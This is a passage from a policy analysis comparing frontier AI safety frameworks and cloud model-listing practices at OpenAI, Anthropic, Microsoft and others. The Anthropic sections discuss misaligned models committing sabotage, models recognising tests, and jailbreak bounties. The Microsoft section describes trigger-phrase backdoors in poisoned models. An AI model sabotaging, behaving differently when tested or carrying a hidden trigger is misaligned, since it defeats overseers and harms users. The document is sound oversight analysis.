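### If a competitor releases a dangerous model

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then change its requirements in that area only if it:

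- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Google makes a similar comparison when it assesses residual risk.

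The objection is that the clause weakens the commitment when competition makes it most needed. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to the pressure on developers to release models quickly. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to conclude that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, but it makes that judgement itself and doesn't define "meaningfully". As with Google's comparison, developers could use one another's releases to justify weaker safeguards.

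The public acknowledgement is a protection because customers and regulators would at least know about the change. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when that comparison makes a release easier to approve. OpenAI could fix this by stating in each system card whether a rival's model affected the decision.

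### Emotional reliance and younger users

The tracked categories don't include emotional reliance on a chatbot or most risks to children. OpenAI still tests for these risks before release and publishes the results in the system card.

To test how a model handles emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, OpenAI uses software that plays a user in a long conversation and responds to what the model writes. OpenAI then measures the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policies. This can reveal problems that a single question would miss, such as a model that gradually encourages a lonely person to depend on it. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

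Astra also has stricter rules for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. It shouldn't engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI tested six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, using difficult examples based partly on real conversations. Astra improved in all six, but OpenAI ran the tests with the protections for minors switched on, so they provide little evidence of how Astra responds to a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult.

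OpenAI mostly compares new models with older ones in these areas and doesn't publish a minimum score for release. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model released later in September, did worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test for minors. OpenAI reported that the drop wasn't statistically significant and released the model. Releasing it may have been reasonable, but without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell how large a drop would have stopped the launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, these results don't go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the card doesn't identify another body that has to approve them.

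## Anthropic: risk reports, executive approval and outside review

Anthropic trains the Claude models and offers them through its own apps, a programming interface and other companies' clouds. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), used to commit the company to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that rule with public goals, regular risk reports, and a few promises to delay that depend on what competitors do.

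Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is still the newest version listed on the company's policy page, which was last updated on December 2. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with narrower legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in a separate compliance framework.

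### The earlier stopping rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, paired levels of dangerous capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

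If testers found that a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, version 2.2 required Anthropic to have its ASL-3 protections in place before releasing the model to the public, whatever competitors were doing. Those protections include filters and stronger security for the model's weights.

The old rule also relied on judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests chosen in advance and began writing a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. That case became difficult to make for the AI research threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it but admitted that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

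### Four thresholds and two sets of safeguards

The 2026 policy has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What puts a model at this level | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended standard for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
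| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replaces the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough access, autonomy and skill at deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit such sabotage |
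| Automated research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and better red teaming | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the recommended standards in the last column. It expects to meet those for known weapons and for misalignment, but doesn't guarantee it.

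The "strong argument" is essentially a safety case. Anthropic prefers it to a fixed list of controls because it can't yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong. Unlike the policies of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the company still tests for cyber abilities and adds safeguards.

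Only the research threshold includes numbers. A model reaches it if it could replace the company's researchers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if the rate of AI progress doubles compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling here means two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled when an 81-fold gain takes one year.

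These numbers still require an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. In July Anthropic also clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if easy improvements are running out and human researchers alone would progress at half their old speed, but AI tools restore the old speed, the model stays below this part of the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend may then continue instead of accelerating. That fairly describes the risk it wants to catch, but the company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without triggering the policy's strongest commitments.

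### Frontier Safety Roadmaps

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees and publishes a redacted one. It reports when it meets or changes a goal and then sets new ones, but has no fixed schedule for new roadmaps.

One of Anthropic's goals from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, and said it was moderately confident of success. It then compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6.

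That goal had a deadline and a point of comparison, which makes it more useful than a general promise to improve red teaming. But Anthropic judged in its own report whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", a phrase that leaves room for interpretation.

Anthropic describes roadmap goals as targets it will grade itself on, not as "hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. If Anthropic misses a goal, the policy requires it to provide an explanation in the next Risk Report, but not to delay a model. The October roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

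### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. It must describe:

- the ways the models could cause a catastrophe;
- the evidence about what they can do and how they behave;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
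- the risk that remains, and why the benefits justify it; and
- any change or lapse in the safeguards since the previous report.

The reports don't follow the release schedule. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, which can be a system card. It has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

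Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on August 14, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". These two conclusions are expert judgements based partly on tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

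According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

The report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The policy doesn't specify what score would amount to replacing the researchers. Reviews tied only to product launches would have missed Model 2, although its effect on research inside Anthropic could matter more than many public releases.

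The duty to report lapses immediately led Anthropic to disclose that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological weapons filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had left vetting to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

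Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Serious misuse therefore looks unlikely, but this finding depends on the model's ability to recognise it. Anthropic also made its February verdict on known weapons less reassuring. The first Risk Report had therefore overstated how well the safeguards worked, and the second corrected this only after the gap had lasted eleven months.

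### Promises that depend on competitors

Some commitments apply whatever other companies do. Anthropic must publish roadmaps and Risk Reports, follow its approval procedure, and maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that can help with known weapons. It promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
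- **Every competitor is careful.** If strong evidence shows that all developers of such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means past the automated research threshold, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because it can help with weapons. They also don't cover a close race in which one developer is careless, which may be when a pause would be most valuable. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

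Third, Anthropic promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, it will make a serious effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Like Google and OpenAI, Anthropic may argue that a model adds little to the danger competitors already create. If that argument is a major factor in its decision to go ahead, Anthropic must still report the full risk, explain the comparison, and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board's members.

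### Who approves a release

Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The RSO, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approves relevant release decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of violations.

Internal experts write the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The two executives then receive the report and the feedback. Requiring both to approve a launch gives the RSO some power to resist an unsafe one, but the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also doesn't protect the RSO from dismissal by the chief executive.

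The board and the Trust normally see a Risk Report after the executives approve it, and neither votes on an ordinary release. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust and receives quarterly updates on reported violations. The Trust gets regular briefings and can order an outside review.

Employees also act as a check, because at least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version were misleading. Staff can report violations anonymously, and can take complaints about the RSO to a board member. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

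### When outsiders must review a report

Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when one isn't compulsory.

The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Together they see the whole report, except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They get 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and they may publish their disagreements. But they can't block a model, and their comments may arrive after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it hopes to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

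A separate outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but does not assess whether its decisions were safe.

Anthropic has also gone further than the policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the RSP, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). If Anthropic has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold, it will need an outside review of its next significantly redacted Risk Report.

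### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, between Risk Reports, so the public case for the model's safety is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card refers to the August report for the overall risk from misalignment.

For biology, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 (help with new ones). Its reasons were that Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered enough to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace a scarce human expert.

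This reasoning depends on the earlier verdict, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before, reached that verdict with some uncertainty. No score in the RSP separates CB-1 from CB-2, so experts have to decide whether a model's mistakes would stop a well-funded team or merely slow it down.

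Anthropic reduced the harm a wrong verdict could cause by giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These safeguards resemble the ones it plans to use for CB-2 models. The verdict still matters for security, because filters don't protect against someone who steals the weights.

On automated research, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The company says external testing was consistent with this conclusion. METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

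The results for which the RSP sets no minimum were mixed. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic temporarily made its cyber filters stricter, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. When testers ran the model as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model they evaluated. It also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, but better in those about biological weapons. Anthropic published these results and released the model.

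For its next release, on November 9, Anthropic varied the safeguards by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security work must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's judgement on the research threshold was more contentious this time, and Mowshowitz (2026) disputes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

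### The dispute over the 2026 change

Anthropic dropped the stopping rule mainly because it believes the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it would lose influence and the ability to study the most capable models, and the world might end up less safe. The company said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It would prefer an outside body to judge every developer's safety case, and Amodei has since proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development.

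Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to influence Anthropic somewhat, but thinks its basic design principle is flexibility. More people have since criticised the company's wider conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement about the company's risk-taking, led by Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation.

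The old rule was less rigid than it sounds, because Anthropic decided when a model had crossed a threshold and could also rewrite the requirements. In May 2025, the month it first released models with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The new policy also gives readers more to examine, such as the disclosure about the missing filters.

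But the critics are right that the policy has become less binding. Under version 2.2, once Anthropic accepted that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to provide the required safeguards, stop, or openly change the policy. Under version 3.4, it can accept that a model has crossed the research threshold, publish its reasons for continuing, and go ahead if a competitor is close and careless. Better reporting helps outsiders criticise such a decision, but it doesn't restrict what Anthropic can decide.

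Anthropic's RSP allows it to pause at any time, but doesn't set conditions it must meet before ending a pause it chose to begin. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

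## What review a model gets when a cloud sells another company's work

Anthropic's review of a Claude model ends when the company decides to release it. Many businesses then rent the model from Microsoft, Amazon or Google rather than from Anthropic. These clouds list their own models alongside ones they resell, in catalogues called Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The checks a model gets can vary a lot, even within one catalogue, though customers may take a listing as a sign that the cloud has checked the model.

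### Which rules cover another company's model

The cloud providers wrote their severe-risk rules mainly for models they build. Amazon's framework does not cover other companies' models on Bedrock, and Google's is evidently meant for its own models too.

Microsoft's framework covers slightly more, but it includes outside models only if Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned them. An unmodified GPT or Claude model appears to fall outside the framework, however capable it is.

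Clouds have good reason to leave testing for severe risks to the developer. OpenAI can test a version of GPT that rarely refuses requests, which a cloud may never receive, and repeating a large uplift study at every cloud would waste experts' time. But if three clouds all rely on Anthropic's conclusion that a model can't help people create new biological weapons, their three listings provide no extra evidence that Anthropic is right.

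Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard leaves a similar gap. Its Developer Chapter covers technology Microsoft builds, and its Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications, so a model that Microsoft only resells doesn't fit neatly into either. If Microsoft builds that model into Copilot, the Copilot feature gets the usual product review. But those tests partly measure Copilot's own filters and permissions, which don't come with the model when it is sold alone.

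### Two groups in Microsoft's catalogue

In spring 2026, Foundry listed more than 1,900 models in two groups. Models "sold directly by Azure", Microsoft's cloud platform, come with Microsoft's own terms and support. Microsoft says it has evaluated these models and subjects them to an internal review based on its responsible AI standards. The vast majority of the models are "from partners and community" and are "typically validated by providers themselves".

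Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* lists OpenAI's models in the directly sold group. Microsoft also sells models from Meta, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek this way, while Claude is in the partner group. Microsoft describes an internal review only for GPT. This difference follows from how Microsoft sells the two models, since GPT and Claude have similar abilities and raise similar risks.

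Customers can't reliably tell a model's group from its developer. Microsoft's list of partner and community models includes some from Meta and Mistral, and even several of Microsoft's own Phi models, so customers have to look up the individual model. Even then, the group only roughly indicates whether Microsoft has tested it.

### The claim about flagship models

Microsoft was more specific in its 2025 transparency report. It said its AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, which covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells GPT models. Red teaming is only one part of a review. Microsoft didn't define "flagship", so smaller and cheaper versions may not have counted. It also didn't report what the testers found in OpenAI's models or whether the testing delayed a listing.

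The 2026 report doesn't appear to repeat the claim or extend it to other developers. Microsoft now describes the team's work as testing "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios" and doesn't say how many of its 2025 operations involved other companies' models.

The statement in the Foundry catalogue covers more models than the 2025 claim, because it applies to every model Microsoft sells directly, including those from Meta and DeepSeek. But it gives customers less information about what Microsoft did, since an "internal review" could mean anything from a check of the paperwork to weeks of attacks on the model.

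### Claude Opus 5.5 on more than one cloud

Customers could rent Claude Opus 5.5 through Foundry by November 2026, two months after Anthropic released it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

Microsoft classifies Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product". Customers buy it through the Azure Marketplace, and Anthropic's commercial terms apply. Before deploying a Claude model for the first time, a customer selects its industry and accepts the marketplace terms. Anthropic alone decides who gets access to the restricted Mythos models.

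Anthropic also operates the service, whether a customer chooses to run Opus 5.5 on Microsoft's infrastructure or Anthropic's. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company can keep and review the content. This differs from Microsoft's older assurance that it hosted everything on its AI platforms itself, with no connection to the developers while a model was running. Under the newer arrangement, customers give up some privacy, but the company that knows Claude best can look for misuse.

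The filters also come mainly from Anthropic. In spring 2026, Microsoft warned that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude when a customer deployed it. Microsoft advised customers to set up their own filters and referred them to Anthropic's safety evaluations. Claude was still trained to refuse some requests, and Anthropic adds its own classifiers to some models.

Businesses also use Claude through Bedrock and Vertex AI (InfoQ, 2026), where monitoring may work differently. Amazon said in October 2025 that Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts and never shares them with Bedrock partners. If that still applies to Claude, Anthropic can't read a suspicious conversation on Bedrock the way it can on Foundry. Automated filters could still block a dangerous request without anyone keeping a copy, but someone who spread harmless-looking questions over several weeks would be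 harder to catch.

Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining its protections against known biological weapons, presumably on every cloud. Amazon's account doesn't explain how those protections work on Bedrock.

The public record for Opus 5.5 is therefore a detailed review by Anthropic and a description of how Foundry sells the model. It doesn't show whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google tested the model's behaviour before offering it, whether any of them saw unpublished results, or who approved the listings. Amazon's framework and its 2025 report are about its own Nova models, so they aren't evidence that Bedrock lists other models without checks. Google's framework isn't a set of listing rules, so it isn't evidence that Google lists models without checks either.

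### An open model from a small developer

Foundry also offers hundreds of models from Hugging Face. Customers can ask Microsoft to add others, but Microsoft's overview of the catalogue gives no criteria for accepting them.

Suppose a two-person firm retrains an open model to give blunter answers and removes most of its refusals in the process. The firm may have no safety staff, no system card, and only its founders to approve the release. If Foundry lists the model, "validated by the provider" could mean that one founder tested it informally for a few hours.

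Microsoft does run security scans before listing some models. Microsoft says it checks its "highest-visibility models" for:

- malware hidden in the files;
- software vulnerabilities;
- backdoors, such as code that makes unexpected network connections; and
- signs that someone has tampered with the model.

According to Dang, a vice president at the security company HiddenLayer, open models go through similar checks before they join a collection curated by Azure AI. Customers can see from a note on the model's page whether Microsoft has scanned it. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system.

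Starting with the most widely used models makes sense, but it leaves out the obscure ones, whose developers may have done the least testing. Ng (2025), in *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, asked whether the lack of a scan meant that a Hugging Face model was unsafe, and whether Microsoft did any other checks. Ng worked for Microsoft, so customers may well find the catalogue just as unclear.

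A clean scan also provides little information about how the model behaves. The two-person firm's model could pass every check on the list and still write a convincing scam email for anyone who asked.

Poisoning is harder to detect than malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the model itself. For example, a poisoned coding model might write secure software until a particular company's name appears in its input, then start adding flaws. An ordinary malware scanner would find nothing, because the files contain no malicious program.

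Microsoft's researchers have developed a scanner that looks for these trigger phrases. They report that part of a phrase can be enough to set off the hidden behaviour. Microsoft presents the scanner as research and doesn't describe it as a requirement for listing a model.

Microsoft runs models in isolated virtual machines, which should make it hard for malicious code in one to reach the rest of Azure. Isolation helps less if customers have connected the model to their own email. Microsoft also acknowledges that no scan catches everything and tells customers to base their trust primarily on the provider. That advice is reasonable for customers of Anthropic, which has published hundreds of pages about its models, but it is hard to follow when customers know little about the provider beyond a username.

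### Certificates, rankings and sales features

A catalogue page mixes safety information with other information that can be mistaken for it. For example, Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Foundry covers how Microsoft manages the platform, not the safety of the models on it. Foundry also ranks selected models by performance. A bank might use the ranking to choose a model that summarises contracts well, but that model could still be easy to jailbreak.

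Many benefits of direct sale are commercial. Customers get guaranteed service levels, support from Microsoft and the option to reserve computing capacity across several models. Microsoft doesn't sell Claude directly, but Anthropic advertises that Claude usage still counts towards a customer's Azure spending commitment. These are good reasons to buy through a cloud, but they aren't evidence that a model is safe.

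Server location is a separate question. InfoQ reported that Claude customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI had European hosting assurances that Foundry lacked. In November, Foundry still offered only worldwide or US processing. This could rule out Foundry for a European hospital with strict rules on patient data, but the server's location would not change how likely Claude is to give bad medical advice.

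### What the customer takes on

Microsoft makes customers responsible for obeying the law, reading the model's documentation, choosing a suitable model and applying appropriate safeguards. The amount of work depends on the model. The table compares three routes through Foundry.

| | GPT, sold directly by Microsoft | Claude, sold through the marketplace | A Hugging Face model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented safety review | OpenAI's, then an internal review by Microsoft | Anthropic's | Typically left to the provider |
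| Who runs the model | Microsoft | Anthropic | The customer, on virtual machines rented from Microsoft |
| Content filters | Microsoft's, on by default | Anthropic's; Foundry had none built in as of spring 2026 | The customer must add them |
| Main terms | Microsoft's | Anthropic's | The model's licence |

Microsoft lists four categories of harmful content for its default filters: violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm. The list doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks, the main subjects of the frontier frameworks. A filter might block a violent threat but miss a calm, technical question about breaking into a hospital's network.

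Customers can also lose the filters by accident. Filtering is on by default for many language models that Microsoft hosts, but it doesn't run if the customer's software connects through a different programming interface. A developer could therefore test a chatbot with filters and launch it without them by switching interfaces. Filtering also isn't available for some types of model.

Customers can switch off the filters on many of these models themselves, but Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that only approved customers could have full control over the filters on OpenAI's models in the same catalogue.

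Suppose a recruitment agency uses an open model from Foundry to build a program that ranks job applicants. The model's page will show its licence and a description, perhaps with performance scores and a note about a security scan. The agency can't learn from these whether its program favours men, so it has to run the matched applications itself.

Microsoft provides tools that can help with this work, including ASSERT, a free program that turns written rules into tests, and an automated red teaming agent. They are useful only if someone at the agency writes sensible rules, reads the results and has the authority to delay the launch.

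The agency takes on even more responsibility if it fine-tunes the model on its past hiring decisions, because the developer will not have tested the version that ranks the applicants. Microsoft's rule about screening heavily fine-tuned models applies when Microsoft does the fine-tuning, so the agency would have to check for itself whether the model still refuses harmful requests and whether it has learned the agency's old biases.

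## How the triggers, tests and approvals compare

Companies publish more complete rules for the models they build than for the ones they resell. The rules for their own models still differ enough that one company could release a model that another would hold back until it added more safeguards.

The table covers each company's rules for its own models and products. It includes government approval only for Alibaba Cloud. "Not published" means the company hasn't made a rule or result public, though it may have one.

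| Provider | What triggers review | What is tested | Outside testing | What a failed test leads to | Who signs off | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Uses that could affect life opportunities, safety or human rights; models that count as frontier in law or that Microsoft has heavily fine-tuned | Product risks; general ability, then weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Optional | More safeguards and a retest; a pause if the risk stays too high | Executive Officers or their delegates for frontier models; not published for products | Framework, yearly report and model cards; number of refusals not published |
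| Google | First outside release of a frontier model; materially stronger versions; trigger for closer review of applications not published | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment; product policies | Optional | Safeguards and, at a critical level, a safety case | "The appropriate governance function"; members not published | Framework, model cards and safety reports; alert scores not published |
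| Amazon | New frontier models and major updates; a security and safety review for all software | Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Optional | A report to senior leadership; no release until safeguards are adequate | "Senior leadership" above a threshold; not published below it | Framework, two Nova evaluations and service cards; passing scores not published |
| IBM | A focal point's referral for uses; every Granite model | The use and its data; harmful answers from Granite | Optional | Guardrails for a project; improvement of any model below 0.8 | Ethics board for referred projects, though its power to refuse is unclear; not published for Granite | Test questions and some scores; board's case numbers not published |
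| Alibaba Cloud | Public services in mainland China; projects and open releases for the company's ethics review | Training data, answers and refusals | Required for a full government filing | Corrections and another attempt; no filing number | Cyberspace Administration of China; not published for Alibaba's own review | Summaries of its policies; Qwen's scores not published |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model planned for release; some internal agents | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Optional | Safeguards before release at High; safeguards during development at Critical | Chief executive or a designated person | Framework and system cards; advisory group's recommendation not published |
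| Anthropic | A release significantly more capable than earlier ones; Risk Reports every three to six months | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research; cyberattacks, without a threshold | Review required for some redacted Risk Reports; otherwise optional | Set protections for known weapons; planned safeguards and a public risk analysis for other thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy, redacted Risk Reports and system cards |

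External testing is optional under the companies' own rules, but the EU's Code of Practice separately requires independent evaluators, with exceptions. Optional testing can still be extensive. Over the past year, Microsoft worked on evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Australia, Singapore and Britain, and launched a red teaming alliance with 18 universities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. But when outside testing is optional, a company can exclude outsiders from the review where their findings would be most awkward.

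OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance framework separate from their best-known frameworks. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document California's SB 53 requires. A promise that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be legally enforceable in the same way.

### Connecting reviews of uses and abilities

IBM's best-known review starts with a proposed use, while OpenAI and Anthropic start with what a model can do. Microsoft, Google and Amazon review both uses and capabilities, so they also need to share findings between the two reviews so that product teams know which weaknesses to plan for.

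Microsoft has published the clearest rule on this. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft gives people who build on a model, including its own teams, documentation that covers the model's performance, suggested tests for the finished system, and risks such as bias that depend on where the model is used. A product decision can also lead to another review. For example, if Microsoft starts letting customers fine-tune a model that has already had a full capability assessment, it may have to do another.

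Google's and Amazon's severe-risk frameworks don't describe a comparable handover. Google considers how widely it will release a model, but the number of users is a poor measure of some risks. For example, a release to 100 people who run a power grid could matter more than a release to a million people.

### Written thresholds and pass marks

Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous abilities mainly in words. IBM and the Chinese authorities set numerical pass marks, but for the simpler question of whether a model's answers are acceptable. It is much harder to decide how many hacking puzzles a model must solve before it is dangerous.

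Krishna and colleagues report that in Amazon's tests, Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85% on general cybersecurity knowledge but solved only 10% of practical hacking challenges without guidance. If Amazon had set a limit of 50%, the model would have exceeded it on the first kind of test and stayed below it on the second. The practical score also leaves out partial progress. In one challenge, the model found the flaw and worked out which part of the program's memory an attacker needed to change, but never produced a working attack. That counts as a failure, although a skilled person might have been able to finish the attack.

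The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging". Written thresholds let experts consider several kinds of evidence together, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the experts applied them strictly or leniently.

OpenAI's mix of indicator scores and expert judgement seems the best of the published arrangements. The company also published some of those scores for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can see where the model passed a threshold and question OpenAI's interpretation.

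### The cyber thresholds side by side

Four of the seven companies have published thresholds for cyberattacks. The companies use similar terms, but a model can reach one company's threshold and stay below another's.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What the model must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, high | Someone of low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown flaws or developing complex malware | More safeguards and a retest before deployment |
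| Microsoft, critical | An unskilled person, or well-funded experts | Help the unskilled person find and exploit major flaws, or let the experts use new methods against strongly protected targets | The same, with the strictest security |
| Google, cyber uplift 1 | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before external release |
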